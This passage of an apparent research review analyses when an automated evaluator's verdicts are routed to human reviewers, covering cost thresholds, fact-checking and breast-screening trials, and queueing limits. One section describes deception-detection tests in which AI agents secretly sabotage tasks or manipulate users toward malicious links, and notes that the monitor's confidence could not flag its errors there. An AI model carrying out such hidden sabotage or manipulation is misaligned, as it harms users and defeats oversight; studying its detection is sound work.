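| Machine unsure, error cheap | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Machine fairly sure, error costly | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| Machine very sure, error cheap | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 | any | −0.0019 | below zero |

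A reviewer with 480 minutes can check 80 of the high-loss items and prevent 16.8 units of loss, or check 48 of the uncertain ones and prevent 3.84. Ranking by the machine's confidence would put the uncertain items first. Ranking by expected loss, *pL*, would put the high-loss items only slightly ahead, at 0.5 against 0.4, even though an hour spent on them prevents more than four times as much loss.

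Reviewing items that the evaluator is very sure about makes the results worse. In 10,000 of them, the reviewer would correct 80 errors and introduce 99. A review helps only if *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *h*), which is about 1.2% here. If only items below that threshold are left, she should stop for the day.

The result for the costly items depends heavily on *g*. Out of 1,000 such verdicts, she corrects 40 and wrongly overturns 19. If *g* were 0.04 instead of 0.02, she would wrongly overturn 38, and the gain per minute would fall from 0.035 to about 0.003, less than the gain for the unsure items. Real reviewers may have a much higher *g*. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged. If those changes were sound, *g* was 0.32, and such a reviewer should leave alone any verdict with less than a 24% chance of being wrong,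 even if she never misses a real fault.

That conclusion assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm, which is often untrue. Sending back a good code change wastes an afternoon, while merging a bad one may expose customers' data. If each mistake has its own loss, the numerator becomes *phL*₁ − (1 − *p*)*gL*₂, where *L*₁ is the loss from leaving an error in place and *L*₂ is the loss from overturning a correct verdict. If *L*₂ is 1 for the high-stakes items and *L*₁ stays at 10, the gain per minute rises to 0.064.

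The reviewer can also choose how long to spend on each item. Suppose that only 40 costly items arrive, so that she finishes them in 240 minutes and has 240 left. She could use the time to check 24 unsure items, which would save 1.92. Or she could give each costly item another six minutes. If that raised *h* to 0.95 and lowered *g* to 0.01, it would save a further 6.8. But with 80 costly items waiting, she should keep to six minutes each, because the first six minutes on a new item save more than the second six on an old one. (The formula treats all minutes as equal, which stops being true when items arrive unevenly and wait in a queue.)

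### When people see the machine's answer

So far *h* and *g* have depended only on the reviewer and the item. In practice they also depend on what the reviewer knows about the machine's verdict, since she may defer to it, ignore it or stop trying. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) avoid modeling each reaction separately by measuring one function, *V*(*x*), the share of cases people get right when they see that a calibrated AI puts the probability of "true" at *x*.

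Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, so the routing rule is to automate wherever

$$V(x) < \max\{x,\,1-x\}$$

A perfectly rational person would never fall below that line, because she could always follow the AI, but real people can if they give their own opinion too much weight.

In the fact-checking experiment, run in July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia material. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. Next to each statement they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access.

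Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and following the AI on every statement would have given 73.3%. But when the AI's probability was 0.5, which is no better than chance, participants were right 62% of the time, so *V*(0.5) = 0.62. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow it. Participants were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

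Agarwal and colleagues then used *V* to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested the policies on new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of these statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
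| People always | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People always | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was accurate to within 1.6 points. Dividing the statements between the AI and people beat full automation by 1.6 points and human decisions with AI advice by 2.6. Once the AI had taken the statements it was confident about, showing people its opinion on the rest made no detectable difference. This makes sense, since a confidence of 55% gives the reviewer very little information. But if people must make every decision, the AI's advice adds several points, and a traffic light display provides nearly all of that gain.

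Seeing the AI's probability made people put in slightly less effort, spending 44.6 seconds on a statement instead of 48.3. The drop was largest where the AI was confident. It barely affected the quality of their own judgement overall, but on statements the AI thought very likely false, the chance that their own judgement was right fell by 2.7 points. People's overconfidence in their own judgement reduced accuracy more. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study that Agarwal worked on judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. An organisation therefore can't assume that *V* for its own reviewers is similar to *V* for these volunteers.

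The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. It combines Sol's probabilities with the old measurements of *V*, so it needed no new participants.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
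| Share that goes to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People still receive about one statement in seven, but they add only about 0.4 points to accuracy (the table's figures are rounded). Most of these statements lie near the edge of the range where people beat the AI, so their advantage is small. At 47 seconds each, the human share of 10,000 statements would take about 18 hours and produce around 40 more correct answers, or one for every 27 minutes of work. With GPT-4o, the figure was about 15 minutes. Agarwal and colleagues give no weight to people's time, and even a small weight would remove many of the remaining reviews. Having a person make every decision would now reduce accuracy by 3.4 points.

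These figures are for amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement. Professional fact-checkers would probably have a higher *V*, so it would be worth sending them more statements. Some labels in the answer key are also incorrect or ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements that Sol had apparently got wrong and attributed 12 of the apparent errors to such labels.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases they receive or how the AI calculated that probability. This assumption fails slightly in the last row of the policy table, where people without AI advice did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also fairly easy for people. The assumption would fail more seriously if people and the AI relied on the same evidence. Here they mostly did not, as the correlation between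 their assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when the human and the AI rely on overlapping evidence. In their example, a doctor counts a test result twice because she does not realise the AI has already taken it into account. With a little overlap, the AI's advice still helps her. With more, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and it is better to withhold it until the AI improves. With a great deal of overlap, she should never see the advice, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the doctor deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, but it bears on how to estimate *h*. A reviewer who relies on the same evidence as the machine will tend to miss the same faults,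 so her general accuracy overstates *h*, which has to be estimated from cases where the machine was wrong.

### Errors the machine is sure about

Every version of the rule requires *p*, which organisations usually take from the machine's own confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. Separate thresholds for passes and flags would help with the evaluator that reported 95% confidence in everything, because its flags are unreliable as a group. A modest sample of the flags would reveal this.

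Smaller groups are harder to find, even if the machine is well calibrated. Suppose there are 10,000 of the very sure items in the earlier example, and the machine is wrong about 100 of them, as its 99% confidence implies, with all 100 errors among 200 items of an unfamiliar kind. The machine is wrong about half of those 200, so reviewing one would save 0.395. Even at ten minutes each, that is 0.0395 per minute, more than for the costly items at the top of the ranking. But the machine's confidence is the same for these 200 as for the other 9,800, so the rule leaves them unreviewed.

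A reviewer could catch errors the machine makes with high confidence, but only if the routing rule does not dismiss the reviewer's opinion for being less confident. Suppose the machine passes 100 items with 90% confidence, and 10 of them are bad. A reviewer checks all 100 and calls 15 of them bad with 60% confidence, and 9 of those 15 are bad. Both are calibrated, but a rule that follows the more confident one would side with the machine on all 15 items, where the machine is right only 40% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated forecasts into a verdict will sometimes be less accurate than the worse forecaster, unless it practically always follows the same one. Such a rule can safely switch to the other forecaster only when that forecaster is completely certain, because a calibrated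 forecaster is never wrong when certain. To combine their judgments reliably in other cases, an organisation needs records of how both judged the same items, together with the correct answers.

Routing makes those records hard to collect. Reviewers see only the items the rule selects, so their verdicts improve the estimate of *p* only for items on which the machine's confidence is low. If the machine is wrongly 99% confident about a new kind of item, *p* will stay at 0.01 until someone reviews such items for a reason unrelated to the machine's score, such as a random draw.

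## Trials of routing work by machine confidence

A good routing rule should make people and machines together more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. People especially struggled to add anything where the AI was already more accurate than they were. Routing might avoid this problem, because an AI that is more accurate than people overall can still be less accurate on the items it is least sure about. Trials in fact-checking, a mixture of reasoning tasks and breast screening have had very different results.

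### A gain on fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a series of experiments at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

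The automated evaluator was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained to break a sentence into factual claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs (which left about 33) and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so 25 matching verdicts out of 33 would give 76%. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

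The human reviewers were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Prolific's pool had been filtered for general competence, but not for skill at fact-checking. A single reviewer was right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority of those was right 80.6% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI. (An appendix puts the human majority at 84.7%, which would still leave the AI ahead.)

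Jain and colleagues then let the AI's verdict stand wherever its confidence was above 62%, and used the human majority on the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone from any rule of this kind is

$$\text{gain} = s\,(H_s - A_s)$$

where *s* is the share of items that go to people, and $H_s$ and $A_s$ are the accuracy of people and of the AI on that share. Here *s* was 14.6%. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so the gain was 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. That is about 30 sentences.

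People were also less accurate on these sentences than on the rest, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's. The published totals imply that people's accuracy fell from about 82% on the sentences the AI kept to 71% on the ones it handed over. The AI's fell from about 92% to 60.5%. If both had fallen by the same amount, the AI would have been more accurate than people on both groups of sentences, and handing sentences over would not have raised accuracy.

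The extra accuracy required a lot of reviewer time. Reviewers averaged about 2.4 minutes a rating, so 5.5 ratings on each of 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. That could be worthwhile for medical advice, but probably not for a chatbot's remarks about old films.

The result also slightly overstates the gain, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing which ones worked best on these same sentences. An organisation has to set its threshold before it knows the answers, so it should expect to gain a little less. Still, the gain was not just luck in choosing the threshold. Several other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, and when Jain and colleagues later collected new human ratings, the 62% threshold gave 90.3%. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same as before, so this did not show how well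 the threshold works on new material.

### Almost no gain on a wider mixture of tasks

Rishub Jain then directed a second study with a different team. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some needed a web search, some were about long stories, and others were science questions at graduate level or harder. Three of the sources tested for deception by having the reviewer read a record of an AI assistant at work and say whether its behaviour was suspicious.

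GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. About 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same questions, and the analysis used at most three human answers per question. Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate the confidence and set thresholds, then tested the rules on the other 952. This avoids the earlier study's problem with its threshold.

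On the test questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of four questions over the AI alone. Three of the four came from FACTS Search, whose questions have answers that people can look up online. The fourth came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correct answer there was always the first option listed, so people who tended to choose the first option would have scored well without knowing the science.

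Routing could not have improved accuracy much. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a rule that always picked the right side would have reached only about 78%. Part of that 8.9% must also be luck, since a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right on half of the AI's errors, and no rule could identify those lucky guesses in advance.

The AI's confidence did little to identify the questions where people could help. Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test questions, chosen from every source, on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and the human majority on 35.2%. Sending the whole group to people would therefore have slightly lowered accuracy, whereas in the fact-checking study people had been almost 11 points better than the AI on its least confident items. But people correctly answered 19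 of the questions the AI got wrong, so perfect routing within the group would have raised accuracy to 53.3%.

Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by drawing one of each at random and checking how often the right answer has the higher confidence. A measure no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The best measure in this study scored 81% across all the sources. Some of that score may come from telling easy sources from hard ones, as the AI was right on 87% of the FACTS Search questions but only 19% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Recognising a question from Humanity's Last Exam does little to help route it, because people were right on only 12.5% of them.

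On the deception tasks, every confidence measure that Xu and colleagues tried scored about 50%. The AI was right on 77% of these transcripts, but its confidence was as high when it was wrong as when it was right. Recalibration cannot fix this, because a routing rule still could not use the confidence scores to identify which verdicts were more likely to be wrong.

Xu and colleagues still think deception is a promising area for combining people and AI, because the two disagreed so often. In transcripts from one source, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary job and sometimes secretly carries out a harmful one. People and the AI gave different answers on 60% of these transcripts. The AI was right on 59%, and the human majority was right on 42% of those in the test set. Calling every transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, because 71 of the 106 contained sabotage. Two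 judges that inaccurate would disagree on about half the transcripts if their errors were unrelated, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

Other studies could well get better results. The reviewers in this one were lay people, and chemists would presumably have done better on the chemistry questions. The reviewers could also consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their errors more like the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested only one model. They chose the number of questions to detect a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking study, but observed one only a quarter as large. They estimate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect. The four extra questions are therefore compatible with no gain, or with one somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

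### What to show the reviewer

Someone has to decide how much of the machine's work to show the person reviewing an item. Jain and colleagues compared ten arrangements, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and another saw an argument for each possible verdict. The rest saw various combinations of the AI's search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

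The results below are for single reviewers on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The figure of 45% follows from the other published figures.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

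Evidence without a verdict was the only display that produced a statistically significant improvement overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but lowered reviewers' scores by about 16 points when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance when people do worse with the AI's help than without it on items the AI gets wrong. Over-reliance is a measurable sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough independent checking.

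Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without any reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither search results alone nor the opposing arguments made a detectable difference, so reviewers may have ignored them.

Reviewers over-relied on the AI despite having seen several warnings that it could be mistaken. Over-reliance also persisted in a further experiment in which reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided reviewers.

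If the accuracy figures in the table's two middle columns stayed the same on items where the AI is more often right, showing a single reviewer the verdict would be the best choice only when the AI was right about 74% to 76% of the time. The reviewer would be more accurate with evidence alone below that range. Above it, the AI's own verdict would be more accurate than a reviewer's with either display, so the item should not go to a person at all. Jain and colleagues later tried using different displays at different levels of confidence, and this did no better than a single display.

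With evidence on screen and several ratings per sentence, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these judgments with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the highest in the study, compared with 89.3% when people worked unaided. The evidence does not account for all of this gain, because the unaided ratings came from the first experiment and the later one was open to people who had already taken part and so had some practice.

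A third round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided reviewers now judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult ones they reached 74.1%, about the same as less practised reviewers had managed with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, as routing reached 90.5% accuracy with it and 90.3% without it. The fullest display, which included the verdict, reasoning and confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

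An organisation with new reviewers therefore has some reason to show them the evidence and hide the verdict. It should test this again as they gain experience, because every display in the study made reviewers slower, and a reviewer who is just as accurate without one can check more items in a day.

Xu and colleagues tried a different kind of help on the questions where their AI was least confident. They showed reviewers its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could have been chance. When the AI was wrong, reviewers still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues regard this as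 over-reliance, but it does not meet the fact-checking study's stricter definition, because people did no worse than they had unaided. Reviewers tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

In another condition, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, sent people the 20% it was least sure about and combined all the answers. The combined answer was right on 29.5% of the questions, compared with 35.2% for the unaided human majority. Splitting helped with FACTS Search, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55% because people could look up separate facts. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an assistant discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI turned this into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

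### One radiologist or two

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists without AI.

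The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the images themselves before looking at the marks. If an examination was in the highest-risk 1%, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

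Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the results of two years' follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
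|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with practically the same number of false alarms. Routing explains the drop in readings but not the increase in cancers found. If radiologists had read each examination exactly as they would have without AI, removing second readings could only have reduced the number of cancers found. The extra detections must have come from the AI's score and marks, or from closer attention by radiologists who had less to read. The trial did not test routing without showing radiologists the score and marks, so these effects cannot be separated.

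Hernström and colleagues wanted the score, which estimated how likely a cancer was, to make radiologists slower to recall low-risk women and less likely to dismiss something in a high-risk one. A similar influence had harmed the work of Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, but Jain and colleagues measured that harm on the sentences where the AI was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. MASAI's figures cover examinations at every level of risk, including the many where the software was reliable. Most of the radiologists also had more than five years' experience, and they often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it had placed in its highest-risk group.

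Interval cancers are the best check on what screening missed, although some start growing only after the examination. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that removing almost half the readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that there were fewer.

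The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. The AI-supported group had 76 more of them but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but others may never have needed treatment. Reassuringly, each group had three cases of the slowest-growing kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue). The higher sensitivity cannot show whether the extra cancers needed treatment, because the calculation counts a harmless cancer found at screening as a success.

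*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany, whose mammograms all still had two readers. Radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to use software from Vara, a company whose staff co-wrote the study. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. On the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area only after a radiologist had called the examination normal.

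Radiologists saw such an alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their minds in 1,077. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every eleven alerts. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the rejected alerts were also right. Because the alert came after the radiologist had decided, it could not lead her to skip her own reading. After statistical adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and radiologists called back about the same number of women.

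The adjustment had to correct for large initial differences between the two groups, because some radiologists used the AI software for examinations it had labelled normal and switched to another program for the rest. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

The label "normal" may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that label and 30 seconds on those with no label or alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the software for the final reading, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomized, so the difference is only suggestive.

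Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the examinations labelled normal, reading would fall by 56.7% and detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. The calculation counts as lost only the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in those examinations. If they had found cancers there at the comparison group's rate, the loss would have been about 36. Either number is small compared with the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, although the loss would matter a great deal to the women concerned.

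In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see the AI's opinion when they read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. The software also differed, but the comparison fits the idea that much of MASAI's gain came from radiologists seeing the AI's opinion.

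### Conditions for a gain

These results look less contradictory when each is set against the same alternatives.

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with AI alone | Human work avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, unaided reviewers | 8.7 points more accurate | 1.6 points more accurate | 85% of sentences |
| Xu and colleagues, best rule | 19.4 points more accurate | 0.4 points more accurate | at least 93% of questions |
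| MASAI | 29% more cancers found | Not tested | 44% of readings |

The mixed-task study's result is disappointing only when compared with the AI alone. Compared with people alone, as in MASAI, it would be the most successful of the three. MASAI cannot show whether radiologists improved on the software, because a radiologist read every examination. An organisation where people now check everything can therefore expect routing to save a lot of their time, provided its automated evaluator is good. It is much less certain that adding people would help an organisation that already relies on machines for everything.

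Routing items to people can beat the AI alone only if people are more accurate than the AI on some group of items, which requires the two to make different errors. Suppose that out of 100 items the AI gets 10 wrong and people get 20 wrong. If the 20 include all of the AI's 10, no routing rule can help. If people are right on 8 of the AI's 10 errors, perfect routing would raise accuracy from 90% to 98%.

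The rule also has to find those items. If the AI is equally confident about all 100, the rule can only choose at random, and giving 15 of them to people would reduce the number of correct answers by 1.5 on average. Good calibration helps an organisation set the threshold, but the AI also has to be less confident in its errors than in its correct answers. The fact-checking AI met this condition, but GPT-5-mini did not on the deception tasks.

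A rule could also send items to people by type, whatever the AI's confidence. In Xu and colleagues' FACTS Search data, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single fact, while the AI did better on questions that required several facts in sequence. In one of the deception sources, people noticed assistants that manipulated the user socially, such as one that steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, and the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the answers afterwards, so someone would have to test such a rule on new items before relying on it.

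Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams are more likely to gain when the AI does part of a task than when it does all of it. The most helpful display in the fact-checking study fits this finding, since the AI gathered the evidence and left the verdict to the reviewer.

Any advantage people have will also change over time. Google DeepMind's reviewers improved with practice, while the models in both studies are now well behind the best available. In the Wikipedia fact-checking experiment, a newer model left far fewer statements worth sending to people. An organisation therefore needs to keep measuring the accuracy of both people and models on the items it routes. This gets harder as the difference between them shrinks, because the number of items needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Jain and colleagues established with 280 sentences that people were 10.8 points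 better. Confirming a 3-point advantage with the same certainty would take about 3,600 items, each with a correct answer to compare against.

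## Queues and the limits of reviewer capacity

A routing rule can choose the right items and still fail if it chooses more than people can review. The earlier ranking by gain per minute treated the day's items as a single batch, with 480 minutes available for review. In practice, items arrive at irregular times, and those that arrive while the reviewer is busy have to wait.

The simplest model of such a queue has one reviewer, who can clear *μ* items an hour on average. Items arrive independently of each other at an average rate of *λ* an hour. If most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), the average time from an item's arrival to its verdict is

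$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

A reviewer who needs five minutes per item on average can clear 12 an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a verdict | Items waiting or under review | Delay that one more item adds for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 2.5 hours |
| 11 | 1 hour | 11 | 11 hours |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 23 | 46 hours |
| 13 | Grows without limit | Grows by 1 an hour | Grows without limit |

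At 10 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has ten spare minutes in every hour, yet the average item takes half an hour from arrival to completion because she cannot save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one. If every review took exactly five minutes, that average would fall to 17.5 minutes, but the queue would still grow without limit at 13 arrivals an hour.

When reviewers are near capacity, sending them a slightly larger share of items can make the queue much longer. If an automated evaluator checks 60 items an hour, reviewers receive about 10 an hour when it sends them 17%, 11.5 at 19% and 13 at 22%.

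The last column of the table comes from the average number of items in the system, which is *λW*. Its rate of change with *λ* gives the total delay that one more item causes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu-\lambda}\right)=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

The first term is the item's own time in the system, and the second is the delay it causes to other items. Chow's rule sends an item to a person when the expected loss from accepting the evaluator's verdict exceeds the loss from a review, which must include both terms. Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and each hour that an item waits has a loss of 0.01. At 10 arrivals an hour, one more item adds 3 hours of delay, a loss of 0.03. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, it adds 48 hours, a loss of 0.48. Accepting a verdict on which the evaluator is only 60% sure has an expected loss of 0.4, so even that item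 should not go to the reviewer.

### Thresholds that move with the backlog

Average rates say little about how long the queue is at a particular moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, derive a rule that uses the current backlog. An LLM answers queries one at a time and reports a confidence level with each answer. The system can release the answer or send the query to a queue of experts. It should send the query when

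$$c_e\,(1-h_j) > M(b)$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $h_j$ is the share of answers at confidence level *j* that are right. *M*(*b*) is the marginal cost of deferral when *b* queries are already waiting: the price of the review plus all the waiting costs that the extra query will add. (It also depends on how much of the working period remains.)

In the paper's experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting query costs 0.03 per round. One query arrives every round, the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight. For the last query of the period, which cannot delay any later ones, the formula gives these thresholds:

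| Queries already waiting | Send the query if the LLM's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | Never, because the queue is full |

Earlier in the period the thresholds are lower still, because an extra query also holds up those that come after it.

$h_j$ is unknown at the start, so the system has to estimate it from the queries it sends to the experts. If the first few reviews at some confidence level go well, a system that relies on the average will stop sending such queries and never collect the reviews that would correct a mistaken estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. This probably understates accuracy at levels with few reviews, so the system sends more of those queries until it has better evidence.

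They prove a limit on how much loss this learning adds, compared with a policy that knows every $h_j$ from the start and faces the same queue. In the worst case, the total added loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries about double the total and halve the added loss per query.

The experiments used mathematics and medical questions with two small Qwen models, and measured confidence by how many of 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement score as the model's actual accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss on these questions as the best learning method. The same policy was competitive on the mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy.

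The guarantee assumes that the mix of queries and the LLM's accuracy at each confidence level never change, so it does not cover an LLM that starts to fail on a new kind of question.

### When the machine's verdict applies in the meantime

In content moderation, a post is either visible or hidden while it waits for review, so the harm from waiting depends on the automated verdict. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts per reviewer each month, or six or seven per second of full-time work.

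Their model covers three decisions: whether to keep or remove each post on arrival, whether to put it in the review queue, and which post a reviewer sees next. A post does harm or good in every period that people can view it, and a review can reverse the initial decision to keep or remove it only for the periods that remain.

For each type of post, the model requires the spread of possible harm, how long such posts stay in circulation, and how many are already waiting for review. Let *r* be the expected loss per period from the better of the two automated decisions, and *ℓ* the number of periods in circulation. The rule adds a post to the queue when *rℓ* times a weight exceeds the number of posts of that type already waiting. With a weight of 1, a post with *r* = 0.2 that circulates for 50 periods joins the queue if fewer than ten posts of its type are waiting. If *r* is 0.02, it joins only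 if none are waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the most waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

Platforms commonly send human reviewers the posts whose average harm score is near zero. Like ranking by the machine's confidence, this can miss posts that are probably harmless but would do great damage if they were not. The rule avoids this because *r* depends on how bad the harm could be.

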